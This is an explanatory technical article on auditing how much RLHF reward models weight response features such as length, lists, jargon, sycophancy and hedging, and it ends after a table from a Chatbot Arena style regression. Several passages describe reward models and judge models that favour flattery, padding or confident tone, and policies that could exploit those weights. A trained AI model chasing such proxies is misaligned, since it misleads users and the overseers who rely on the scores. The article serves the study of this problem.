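# Auditing which features of a response a reward model weights more than its designers intend

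## What it means for a reward model to weight a feature

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good the response is. Training a chatbot requires scoring far more responses than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the rest. Training a chatbot this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

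A reward model's score is a single number, but responses differ in many ways at once, such as length, layout, how confident they sound, and how far they agree with the user. Any such describable property is a feature. A reward model weights a feature if its score changes with the feature, and it overweights the feature if the score changes more than the designers intended. However, "the score changes with the feature" can be defined precisely in several ways, which can give different numbers for the same reward model, sometimes with different signs.

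### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to put a number on either. The usual training data therefore consist of one prompt, two responses, and a mark for the response that a labeller preferred. To get from such pairs to scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out as follows. Each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, so that $r$ can be any number at all, the formula for two responses becomes

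$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $R$ is the score, and $P$ is the probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two responses score equally, $P$ is 50 per cent. If $y_1$ scores one point higher, $P$ is 73 per cent, and if it scores two points higher, $P$ is 88 per cent.

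Developers usually build the network by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into the score. They then adjust the parameters to minimize the average of the loss $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is large when the rejected response scores higher and close to zero when the chosen one scores much higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls this procedure logistic regression on reward differences.

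The data doesn't record why a labeller chose one response over another. If labellers tended to pick longer answers because they were more complete, the network can lower its loss by rewarding completeness, length, or a mixture of the two. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one.

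Developers then use the finished reward model for several purposes, which *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) lists as post-training, best-of-n sampling and evaluation. In post-training, the policy (the language model being trained) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In evaluation, developers use the scores to compare language models. If a reward model gives extra points for lists, lists become more common in post-training and best-of-n sampling, and models that write lists rank higher in evaluation.

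Judge models and rubric graders now do much of the scoring that reward models do. A judge model is an ordinary language model instructed to choose the better of two responses, and a rubric grader checks a response against written criteria and combines the results. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), which trains a rubric generator and a judge together, describes a shift in the field from scalar Bradley–Terry models towards both kinds of evaluator. However, Lambert notes that judge models tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on tests of reward modelling.

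Scorers that use written criteria can still have hidden weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues for rubrics roughly because they keep apart the dimensions that a scalar score collapses into one. But one result it cites against scalar scores, that any finite set of criteria completely misses some possible true reward, counts just as much against rubrics. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper from Meta, finds that rubrics often lack coverage, get the direction of a preference wrong, or contain highly correlated criteria. Two criteria that nearly always agree amount to one criterion with double weight, whatever the rubric's author intended. Lamparth and colleagues define a weight for any scalar reward, including rubric scores.

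### Weights that nobody wrote down

Saying that a reward model weights length is a claim about its inputs and outputs, namely that its scores depend on how long the responses are. A wine taster can weight sweetness in the same sense, giving sweet wines two points more than dry ones without ever having written down a formula. No single parameter in an eight-billion-parameter reward model is the weight on length. Even the final linear layer multiplies unlabeled entries of an internal state, none of which is a word count. But anyone who can submit responses and read the scores can test whether the model weights length.

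One way to make the claim exact is to fit a formula to the scores. Lamparth and colleagues do this with a quantity they call linear reliance. An auditor chooses $K$ features, measures them on every response, and stacks the measurements in a column $\Phi(x,y)$. The auditor also chooses an audit distribution, meaning the prompts and responses on which to measure. Linear reliance is then

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi R],$$

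where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the audit distribution. The term $\mathbb{E}[\Phi R]$ captures how each feature goes together with the score. The $K \times K$ matrix $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]$ captures how the features go together with each other, and its inverse removes that overlap, so that length gets no credit for what layout does. (The inverse exists only if no feature is an exact combination of the others.) The entries of $g$ are the coefficients of the best linear fit, the one with the smallest mean squared error, and estimating them is ordinary regression. Lamparth and colleagues are explicit that such a coefficient is not a direct causal effect. The adjustment covers only the features on the list, and an unlisted property that tends to accompany length can leak into the coefficient for length.

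The average treatment effect is an attempt at the causal quantity. Reber and colleagues take a feature that is either present or absent and define

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where $X$ is a prompt and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of one response, identical except that $Y(1)$ has the feature and $Y(0)$ lacks it. Their reason for wanting this is a simple failure. Suppose the negative responses in a data set also happen to have more typos and sloppier formatting. Compare the average score of the positive responses with that of the negative ones, and the difference mixes sentiment with typos. It can come out large even for a reward model that is completely insensitive to sentiment.

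Normally only one of the two versions exists, so someone has to produce the other, typically by instructing a language model to rewrite the response. For some features, a second version that changes only that feature is hard even to imagine. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of length and exclamation marks. A very short response has no room for many exclamation marks, so nobody can add many without making it longer. Reber and colleagues also split the average effect into the effect on responses that already have the feature and the effect on responses that lack it. These two effects need not be equal.

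Local sensitivity is the narrowest of the definitions. It is the difference $R(x,y') - R(x,y)$ between the scores of one response $y$ and one edited version $y'$. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) gives an example. The prompt is a question about whether a military takeover after an election can ever stabilise a country, and the edit triples the spaces between the words of the answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Bradley–Terry reward model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark when the paper was written, scores the edited version higher. This result covers only one answer and one edit. Averaging local sensitivities over many responses gives the average treatment effect, provided the edits change only the feature.

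An invented example shows how much the numbers can differ. It has two prompts, one asking how to descale a kettle and the other asking whether a certain film is worth seeing, with 100 responses to each. Including a list adds 2 points to a kettle response's score and subtracts 1 point from a film response's score. Nothing else affects the score. Fifty of the kettle responses contain a list, but only 10 of the film responses do.

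The local sensitivity to adding a list is $+2$ or $-1$, depending on the response. The average treatment effect over all 200 responses is $(100 \times 2 - 100 \times 1)/200 = 0.5$. For linear reliance, the features are the presence of a list and one indicator for each prompt. The coefficient on lists is 1.21, more than twice the average effect, even though the example has no noise and no omitted features.

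The gap arises because least squares estimates the effect of a list only from prompts where some responses have one and others do not. Each prompt counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of its responses with a list: 0.25 for the kettle and 0.09 for the film. The coefficient is therefore $(0.25 \times 2 - 0.09 \times 1)/0.34$. Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, shows that the regression coefficient of a yes-or-no variable is a weighted average of the effect on those who have it and the effect on those who lack it, with the larger weight on the smaller group. In the example, 30 per cent of responses contain a list, and the average effect on them (1.5 points) gets 79 per cent of the weight. The weights are similarly lopsided in a set of real job postings that *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) analyses, where 13 per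 cent of the jobs are remote and the effect for them gets 81 per cent of the weight.

Probably none of these measures is the single correct weight on lists. Linear reliance describes a pattern in the scores of existing responses, while the average treatment effect predicts how a rewrite would change the score on average. Even that average can mislead someone worried about training, because optimisation against this invented scorer would favour lists on the kettle prompt and discourage them on the film prompt, and 0.5 matches neither tendency.

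### What the score leaves undetermined

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 3 to the score of every response to the kettle prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to a constant, which can differ between prompts. If a poem scores 7 and a proof written for another prompt scores 5, that does not mean the poem is better. *ResponseRank* (2025), which describes a method for learning how strong preferences are, concludes that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

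A regression without prompt indicators can mistake the constants for an effect of the feature. In the example, regressing the score on the presence of a list, with a single intercept, gives a coefficient of 1.5. Adding the 3 points to all kettle responses raises the coefficient to 2.93, although no preference between any two responses to the same prompt has changed. This happens because lists are more common on the kettle prompt, so the regression attributes part of that prompt's arbitrary bonus to lists. Local sensitivity and the average treatment effect do not change, since they compare versions of one response to one prompt.

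Lamparth and colleagues propose correcting linear reliance by subtracting from every score and every feature its mean over the responses to the same prompt, then running the regression on the centred values. In the example, this gives 1.21 with or without the extra points, the same as the regression with prompt indicators. They suggest computing both the pooled and centred versions. If a feature has a large pooled coefficient but a small centred one, its apparent weight comes from differences between prompts, which the policy cannot exploit because it does not control the prompt.

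Another problem is that reward models can score on different scales, so a list bonus of 2 points in one and half a point in another is no evidence that the first weights lists more. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The Bradley–Terry loss does constrain the scale, by equating a one-point lead with a 73 per cent chance of winning, but the size of the gaps still depends on the labels and the training recipe. Inconsistent labellers produce probabilities nearer to 50 per cent and hence smaller gaps. Lambert describes a variant of the loss from Llama 2 that subtracts a margin from the score difference, for instance 3 when the labeller rated one response 5 and the other 2. The gap must then be 3 points wider to reach the same loss. (Llama 3 dropped the margin.)

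Scale does matter once training starts. With the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal end point of training has a closed form,

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

in which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi^{*}$ the trained policy, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. A constant per prompt multiplies all responses to that prompt by the same factor and drops out. A change of scale does not drop out: doubling $R$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair and still produce different policies.

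To compare weights across reward models, researchers usually standardise them by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of that model's scores on some set of responses. Suppose a list adds 2 points in reward model A, whose scores have a standard deviation of 4, and half a point in reward model B, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A's weight is larger in raw points, but B's is larger in standard deviations, at 1 compared with 0.5 for A. Features need similar scaling, since a coefficient per hundred words is a hundred times the coefficient per word even though both describe the same effect.

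Standardising has its own problems. A standard deviation pooled over prompts includes the arbitrary per-prompt constants, so the auditor should calculate it within prompts. It also depends on which responses are in the set. Adding gibberish responses with very low scores increases the standard deviation and shrinks every standardised weight, even though the reward model still treats lists the same way. A standardised weight also doesn't carry over directly to training. Some implementations rescale the scores batch by batch during training, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that these divide by the spread of scores among the policy's current responses, which an audit on a fixed set does not control.

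### Same reward model, different responses

Lamparth and colleagues call linear reliance a statistic of the score, the feature list and the audit distribution together, not a property of the score alone. The exception is a score that is exactly a linear combination of the listed features, which nobody expects of a neural network. In that case, regression recovers the same coefficients from any set of responses varied enough to separate the features' effects.

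*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that the best-fitting straight line through a curved relationship depends on where the data points fall along the curve. If a score rises by one point per hundred words up to 300 words and then stays flat, an audit of responses between 100 and 300 words will find a weight of one point per hundred words, while an audit of responses between 400 and 800 words will find a weight of zero. Both fits are perfect, so neither auditor sees a sign that the straight line is wrong for the full range. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) describes this problem: a wrong model is more likely to look right when the data cover a narrow range.

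Average treatment effects avoid the curve-fitting problem but still depend on the mix of prompts. In the kettle and film example, the average effect of a list was 0.5 with equal numbers of responses to each prompt, but it would be 1.7 with nine kettle responses for every film response.

Wang and colleagues found much the same thing in a real reward model, the Skywork model that scored the triple-spaced answer higher. They had three language models rewrite responses to add or remove one formatting feature, then averaged the difference in score between the versions with and without it. They did this for 512 prompts drawn at random from a broad mixture of instruction-tuning and preference data, and separately for 64 synthetic prompts that ask for how-to guides to everyday tasks. The table gives the mean differences with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

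| Feature | Mixed prompts | How-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| List | 0.02 ± 0.14 | 2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Bold | 0.39 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.17 |
| Italic | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Exclamation | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Link | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Affirmative | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

Lists carry the largest weight of all seven features on the how-to prompts, but an auditor who used only the mixed prompts would conclude that this reward model gives lists no weight. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a lead of 0.02 has about a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one with a lead of 2.30 has a 91 per cent chance. The weights of the other features change less between the two sets. The penalty for links nearly disappears on the how-to prompts, while emojis lower the score on both sets.

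Lists may still affect the reward on individual mixed prompts, even though the average effect is near zero. For example, if a tenth of those prompts were how-to questions with the same bonus of 2.30, an average of about −0.23 on the rest would bring the overall average to 0.02. Wang and colleagues do not report such a breakdown, so this is only one possibility. The two sets also differ in source as well as topic, since one comes from existing data sets and a language model wrote the other. Still, the gap between their averages is many times wider than the confidence intervals, and Wang and colleagues chose to search for biases one topic at a time partly because of such cases.

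An audit should therefore name its prompts and responses whenever it reports a weight, especially because the policy's own responses after training may resemble neither set. A weight of 2.30 may not be too high, since lists suit instructions and a designer may well want the score to favour them there. To call it an overweight, an auditor must compare it with an intended weight from a source outside the reward model, such as human votes, a judge model or a written rule.

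## How the intended weight is fixed

Designers seldom write down how much a feature should weigh, but they do write rules for how their models should behave. One example in OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) fixes a weight exactly. An assistant marking a proof of the Pythagorean theorem should give the same mark whether the student's name is Mike or Maria, so the intended weight on the name is zero. Most of the rules are looser. Under the heading "Don't be sycophantic", for instance, the assistant may acknowledge or empathise with a user's opinion but should not change its stance just to agree. This implies that sycophancy should lower a response's score, but not by how much.

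The intended weight can also change with the prompt. When a user asks about dizzy spells, OpenAI wants the response to briefly suggest seeing a doctor. A reward model based on this document should reward this suggestion on medical questions, but presumably not on unrelated ones.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tests 225 clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec with 596 prompts. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the overall scores too seriously, partly because they are "not weighted by importance". So OpenAI's own test of its rules doesn't specify how much one rule should count against another.

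Auditors therefore use proxies for the designers' intention. They collect human votes, run a judge model, specify how a few types of answer should rank, or decide that style should have no weight when correctness is held constant.

### Votes on counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two responses to one prompt that should differ in only one feature. If people mostly pick the version without the feature and the reward model mostly picks the version with it, the auditor can conclude, without asking the designers what weight they intended, that the model overweights the feature. The method assumes that designers want whatever most raters pick.

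Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, audited five features this way: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 pairs of responses for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, the prompts were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy prompts were generated questions with an opinion built in, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness prompts were questions about research on language processing, 78 of them written by people. GPT-4o produced both responses in each pair, using the double rewrite that Reber and colleagues devised.

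Three raters judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom rated four of the features. Three of the paper's authors rated vagueness because the questions needed expertise. The audit covered four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

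Write $\Delta_i$ for the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version in pair $i$. Let $H_i$ be 1 if the human majority preferred the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. The two measures are then

$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \mathrm{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - H_i\,\big|,$$

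where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which model and majority disagree. A judge model gives no score, so its choice takes the place of the sign of $\Delta_i$.

The average of $H_i$ is the human skew, and the model's skew minus the human skew is the closest measure here of overweighting. Miscalibration can't be smaller than the gap between the skews, but it can be high even when there is no gap. Suppose a model prefers the longer response in pairs 1 to 5 of ten, and people prefer it in pairs 6 to 10. Both skews are 50 per cent, so on average the model gives length no more weight than people do. But miscalibration is 100 per cent, because the model and people disagree on every pair.

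Skew alone would have misled an auditor about these reward models. Skew was highest for structure, where the models preferred the structured response in 89.5 per cent of pairs on average. But people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was lowest for this feature, at 12.6 per cent. For jargon, average skew was only 47.5 per cent, but people chose the jargon-laden response just 20.9 per cent of the time. The models preferred the longer response in 60.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. They preferred the vague response about 61 per cent of the time and disagreed with the raters on more than half of those pairs. They preferred the sycophantic response slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6 per cent of the pairs. Average miscalibration across all five features was 39.4 per cent.

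For jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues report that reward models and people disagree on more than 50 per cent of pairs. Two parties who chose independently, at rates of 47.5 and 20.9 per cent, would disagree on about 49 per cent. An auditor who knew which of two such responses the reward models scored higher would therefore learn almost nothing about which one people liked.

They also correlated the difference in each feature between two responses with which response was preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, which is true of the sizes of the correlations but omits that people slightly disfavoured these features while the model favoured them.

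### The training labels as a rival reference

To find the source of the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork training data. When only one response was structured, the label favoured it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, the label favoured it 54.4 per cent of the time. They conclude that reward models pick up modest imbalances in the labels and may amplify them.

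That explanation fits some features better than others. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation between feature and label was about the same in the training data as in the new votes, so label imbalance does not obviously explain the overweights on length and vagueness. The analysis of the training data is also correlational, and all four reward models share one collection of that data. Skew fell on all five features when the researchers retrained the models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the feature. This shows that new labels can change the weights, but not that the original labels caused the overweights.

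Jargon raises a more awkward problem for this approach, because the training labels also record preferences and slightly favour jargon, while the new votes go against it four to one. A reward model with a skew of 47.5 per cent overweights jargon by the standard of the new votes but not by that of the labels. The two standards are not quite comparable, because jargon in ordinary training pairs comes with other features, such as expertise, which the rewritten pairs try to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature also makes it more noticeable to raters. The new votes seem the better reference for how much reward jargon alone should get, but a designer who only wanted the reward model to reproduce its labels would have less reason to object to the skew.

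### Why raters are an imperfect stand-in

Raters' votes are noisy, and the amount of noise differs by feature. The appendix to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives agreement rates that exclude ties and fully split votes, and count a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two thirds. You can use these rates to calculate how often the raters were unanimous.

| Feature | Pairs with a majority | Unanimous pairs |
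|---|---|---|
| Structure | 95 | 40 |
| Jargon | 91 | 29 |
| Length | 89 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 19 |
| Vagueness | 98 | 56 |

The majority vote on any single one of these pairs is weak evidence, because the raters were unanimous on only 16 per cent of the length pairs and 22 per cent of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous on 25 per cent. The raters could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, so these figures do not show that they agreed less than chance.

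Noise in the raters' labels affects the overall rates less than it affects miscalibration. People preferred the longer response in 30 of 89 pairs, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. Miscalibration depends on the label of every pair, so if the majority label is wrong on a fifth of them, even a reward model with perfect judgement would show 20 per cent miscalibration. Some of the 39.4 per cent therefore comes from rater noise, and the gap between the skews is the safer number to report.

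People also sometimes change their judgments of the same responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. Consistency was low when the first verdict was only "slightly better", and the researchers kept only the "much better" verdicts for testing models. An audit that did the same would have cleaner labels but would lose the close calls, where a small stylistic preference probably matters most.

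More votes would reduce noise but not the mistakes that most raters share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) in effect audited the raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers marked responses for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or getting a fact wrong. A separate group gave the same responses an overall mark from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues then regressed the overall marks on the errors using the Lasso, which sets small coefficients to zero. Refusals lowered the overall mark the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misstatements of what the prompt had said.

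One possible reason is that the raters often missed factual errors. In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the language models answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers marked 300 examples for each type of error as a benchmark. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive responses. They found more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The benchmark is not neutral, because the researchers knew the hypothesis, but the pattern fits the idea that raters partly judge truth by tone. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues note that good responses may simply seem more assertive.

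If raters reward a confident tone, their votes set the intended weight on confidence too high, and a reward model that has learnt the same preference from similar raters will look well calibrated in an audit. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this concern beyond English.

Presentation can also sway an overall vote, even when voters find little difference in substance. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared a human's annotations of ableist language with an AI's. They agreed with both to a similar degree when judging sentence by sentence, but when choosing between the full sets, 43.9 per cent preferred the AI's and 23.4 per cent the human's. The researchers attributed this preference to style and structure.

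Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and incentivised raters, but the incentives may not achieve much. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people corrected AI-suggested labels. Performance-based pay for the best annotators made no meaningful difference, while people with a more negative attitude to AI made more corrections, including unnecessary ones. This is only indirect evidence, because checking suggested labels is a different task from comparing two chatbot responses, but it suggests that differences between raters can matter more than how much they are paid.

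### Judge models as the reference

A judge model is cheaper than a crowd of human raters and can evaluate every pair. Using one as the reference assumes that its judgments match what the designers intended, or at least that its errors differ from the reward model's.

That assumption clearly fails for sycophancy. The three judge models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* preferred the more agreeable response in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50 per cent. The raters were rarely unanimous on these pairs, so the 50 per cent probably reflects indifference more than a preference for flattery half of the time. The judges' preferences also differed greatly from people's on length and vagueness.

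The choice of reference can therefore reverse a finding. The reward models in the same study preferred the agreeable response slightly less often than people did, so by the human votes they weight agreement about right or a little low. They underweight it by 25 points or more when the judges are the reference, and a developer who trusted the judges would adjust the reward model towards flattery. On a strict reading of OpenAI's rule, rewarding agreement in even half of such pairs may be too much.

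The opposite case is harder to notice. If a reward model and a judge both rate the agreeable response higher 80 per cent of the time, the gap between them is zero, so the audit shows no overweight. This is a particular danger when the reward model was trained on labels from a similar judge.

A judge with better instructions might do better. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their judges only the question and the two responses and asked which response was better, so the results show the judges' default preferences. Guo and Wolfe instead have their grader, GPT-5 Thinking, apply a text the designers wrote. They give it the whole Model Spec and a short rubric for each prompt, and take the median of five scores. They also test each rubric on invented responses that people have labelled compliant or non-compliant. When the verdict and the label differ, they check whether the rubric, the grader or the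 human label was wrong. This method yields a verdict of compliant or non-compliant, but it doesn't determine how many points to deduct for a breach.

### A written order of answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do without voters for one feature, the expression of uncertainty. They write down the order in which a sound reward model should rank four answers to a question:

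$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

Here $r$ is the score, $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $+U$ means that the answer opens with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". OpenAI's Model Spec gives the same order, with "no answer" in the middle. Two developers of such rules agree on this order, which is decent evidence that it reflects what designers want.

The order works only if someone knows the right answer and every answer is either right or wrong, so it can't rank a long response with nine true claims and one false one. Fein and colleagues therefore test it on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge.

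They also limit the demand to reward models that are capable on the task. Under this order, a hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, but a reward model that cannot tell the two apart has to treat the hedge the same way in both. Because the intended effect depends on correctness, hedging has no single intended weight. Suppose a hedge lowers the score of a correct answer by one point and raises the score of a wrong one by one point, as intended. Its average effect is zero if half the answers are correct and −0.6 if 80 per cent are. An auditor who saw only the −0.6 might report a bias against uncertainty in a reward model that has none, so auditors have to measure the effect separately for correct and incorrect answers.

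The order also leaves open the sizes of the gaps between scores, which determine when hedging raises a policy's expected reward. Let $a = r(C) - r(C{+}U)$ be the reward a hedge loses when the answer is right, and $b = r(I{+}U) - r(I)$ the reward it gains when the answer is wrong. A policy whose answer is right with probability $p$ gains on average by hedging if $(1-p)\,b > p\,a$, that is, if $p < b/(a+b)$. With invented scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0 for $C$, $C{+}U$, $I{+}U$ and $I$, this threshold is 50 per cent. It is 75 per cent with scores of 4, 3.5, 1.5 and 0, and 25 per cent with 4, 2.5, 0.5 and 0. All three sets of scores satisfy the written order. OpenAI says that hedging should depend on how serious a wrong answer would be for the user, so the intended threshold is presumably higher for a drug dose than for a film's release date.

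### Style should count for nothing

The simplest stand-in for the intended weight is zero. Fein and colleagues use it for length, with correctness held fixed. For grade-school mathematics problems, a language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or padded.

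Anyone can run this test without raters or a judge. It assumes that the designers care only about correctness, which is plausible for sums but much less so for advice, where a longer answer may contain more useful information. Fein and colleagues do not claim that length should be neutral everywhere.

Even when extra words add nothing, zero may be the wrong intended weight for length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people preferred the longer response in only a third of the pairs that tested length. A reward model that shared their mild dislike of padding would count as biased if the intended weight were zero, but not if it were set from people's votes. The votes seem the better guide here, since few designers would want a 477-word answer to an arithmetic problem to score as well as a 171-word one.

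Fein and colleagues also mention a weaker form of the rule that is easier to defend, which is that verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer an incorrect response. This form allows a nonzero weight on length but limits it relative to the weight on correctness.

### Exchange rates

One weight can be expressed in terms of another, as an exchange rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit finds that doubling the length of a response raises its score by 0.4 and that a factual error lowers it by 1.2. Three doublings then offset one error, because $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. A 1,200-word response with a factual error scores the same as an otherwise equal 150-word response without one.

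Few designers could say whether 0.4 is too much reward for doubling an answer's length. But without naming an intended score, most could say whether they would accept an error in exchange for an answer eight times as long. If they would not, and the reward model scores the longer answer with the error as high as the shorter one without it, the model overweights length relative to accuracy.

The ratio also avoids the scale differences that make raw weights hard to compare. Multiplying all scores by ten turns 0.4 and 1.2 into 4 and 12, but three doublings still offset one error. Auditors can therefore directly compare two reward models with quite different score ranges by how many doublings offset an error in each.

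A designer may not want extra length to ever make up for an error. A reward model that adds a fixed bonus each time length doubles can meet this requirement only over a limited range of lengths. If the longest response the system allows is 16 times as long as the shortest, length can double four times. To keep the total bonus below the penalty of 1.2 for an error, the bonus per doubling must stay below $1.2/4 = 0.3$. A bonus of 0.4 exceeds that limit by 0.1.

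The accuracy of the exchange rate depends on the accuracy of the two weights used to calculate it. If an error is known only to lower the reward by between 0.8 and 1.6, offsetting it takes between two and four doublings of length, or a response 4 to 16 times as long. The calculation also assumes that every doubling raises the reward by the same amount and that an error lowers it equally in long and short responses. An auditor can check both assumptions by measuring the weights separately for short and long responses.

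Ratios can also show that two stand-ins for the intended weight conflict. In the regression by Hosking and colleagues, a refusal lowered a response's rating more than a factual error did, whereas OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. The comparison is rough, because a factual error may be one slip in an otherwise usable response, and the refusals were of reasonable requests. But a reward model that reproduced those raters' relative weights could reward a policy for guessing when OpenAI would prefer that it give no answer.

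## Regressing scores on measured features

Ordinary regression is the easiest way to measure how heavily a reward model weights each feature. The auditor needs only a large set of responses, their scores, and a measurement of each feature, and doesn't have to rewrite responses or collect new votes.

The auditor starts by collecting two or more responses to each of many prompts and running the reward model on all of them. Next come the features. A few lines of code can count words, headings or exclamation marks. Code can't recognise flattery, so for features like that auditors use a labelling model, a language model that reads both responses and answers a question such as which one is more polite. The auditor then fits the difference in score between two responses to the differences in their features:

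$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\big[\phi_k(x,y_1) - \phi_k(x,y_2)\big] + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the measurement of feature $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features leave unexplained. The weight $w_k$ is the number of points the score rises per unit of feature $k$ when the other listed features stay the same. Taking differences within a prompt cancels the arbitrary constant in that prompt's scores, so with two responses per prompt this is the centred version of linear reliance. Statistical software gives a standard error for each weight, and about two standard errors on either side make a 95 per cent interval. (If several pairs share a prompt, the auditor should resample whole prompts to get the interval, because such pairs are not independent.)

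Human raters usually only choose between two responses, so a fit to their votes uses logistic regression. The model is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores replaced by a weighted sum of feature differences.

Regression weights describe a reward model only if the regression is fitted to that model's scores. Three of the best-known regressions were fitted to people's choices instead, so their weights describe people's preferences. An auditor can use them to find out which preferences a reward model could have learnt from its training data, but not which ones it did learn.

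### Fits to human votes

LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, wanted to rank chatbots without rewarding them for style. The site's usual ranking comes from a logistic regression with one coefficient per chatbot. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) adds four features to this regression that code can count: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then normalised. Dividing by the sum makes the gap between 20 and 40 tokens much larger than the gap between 500 and 520.

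| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

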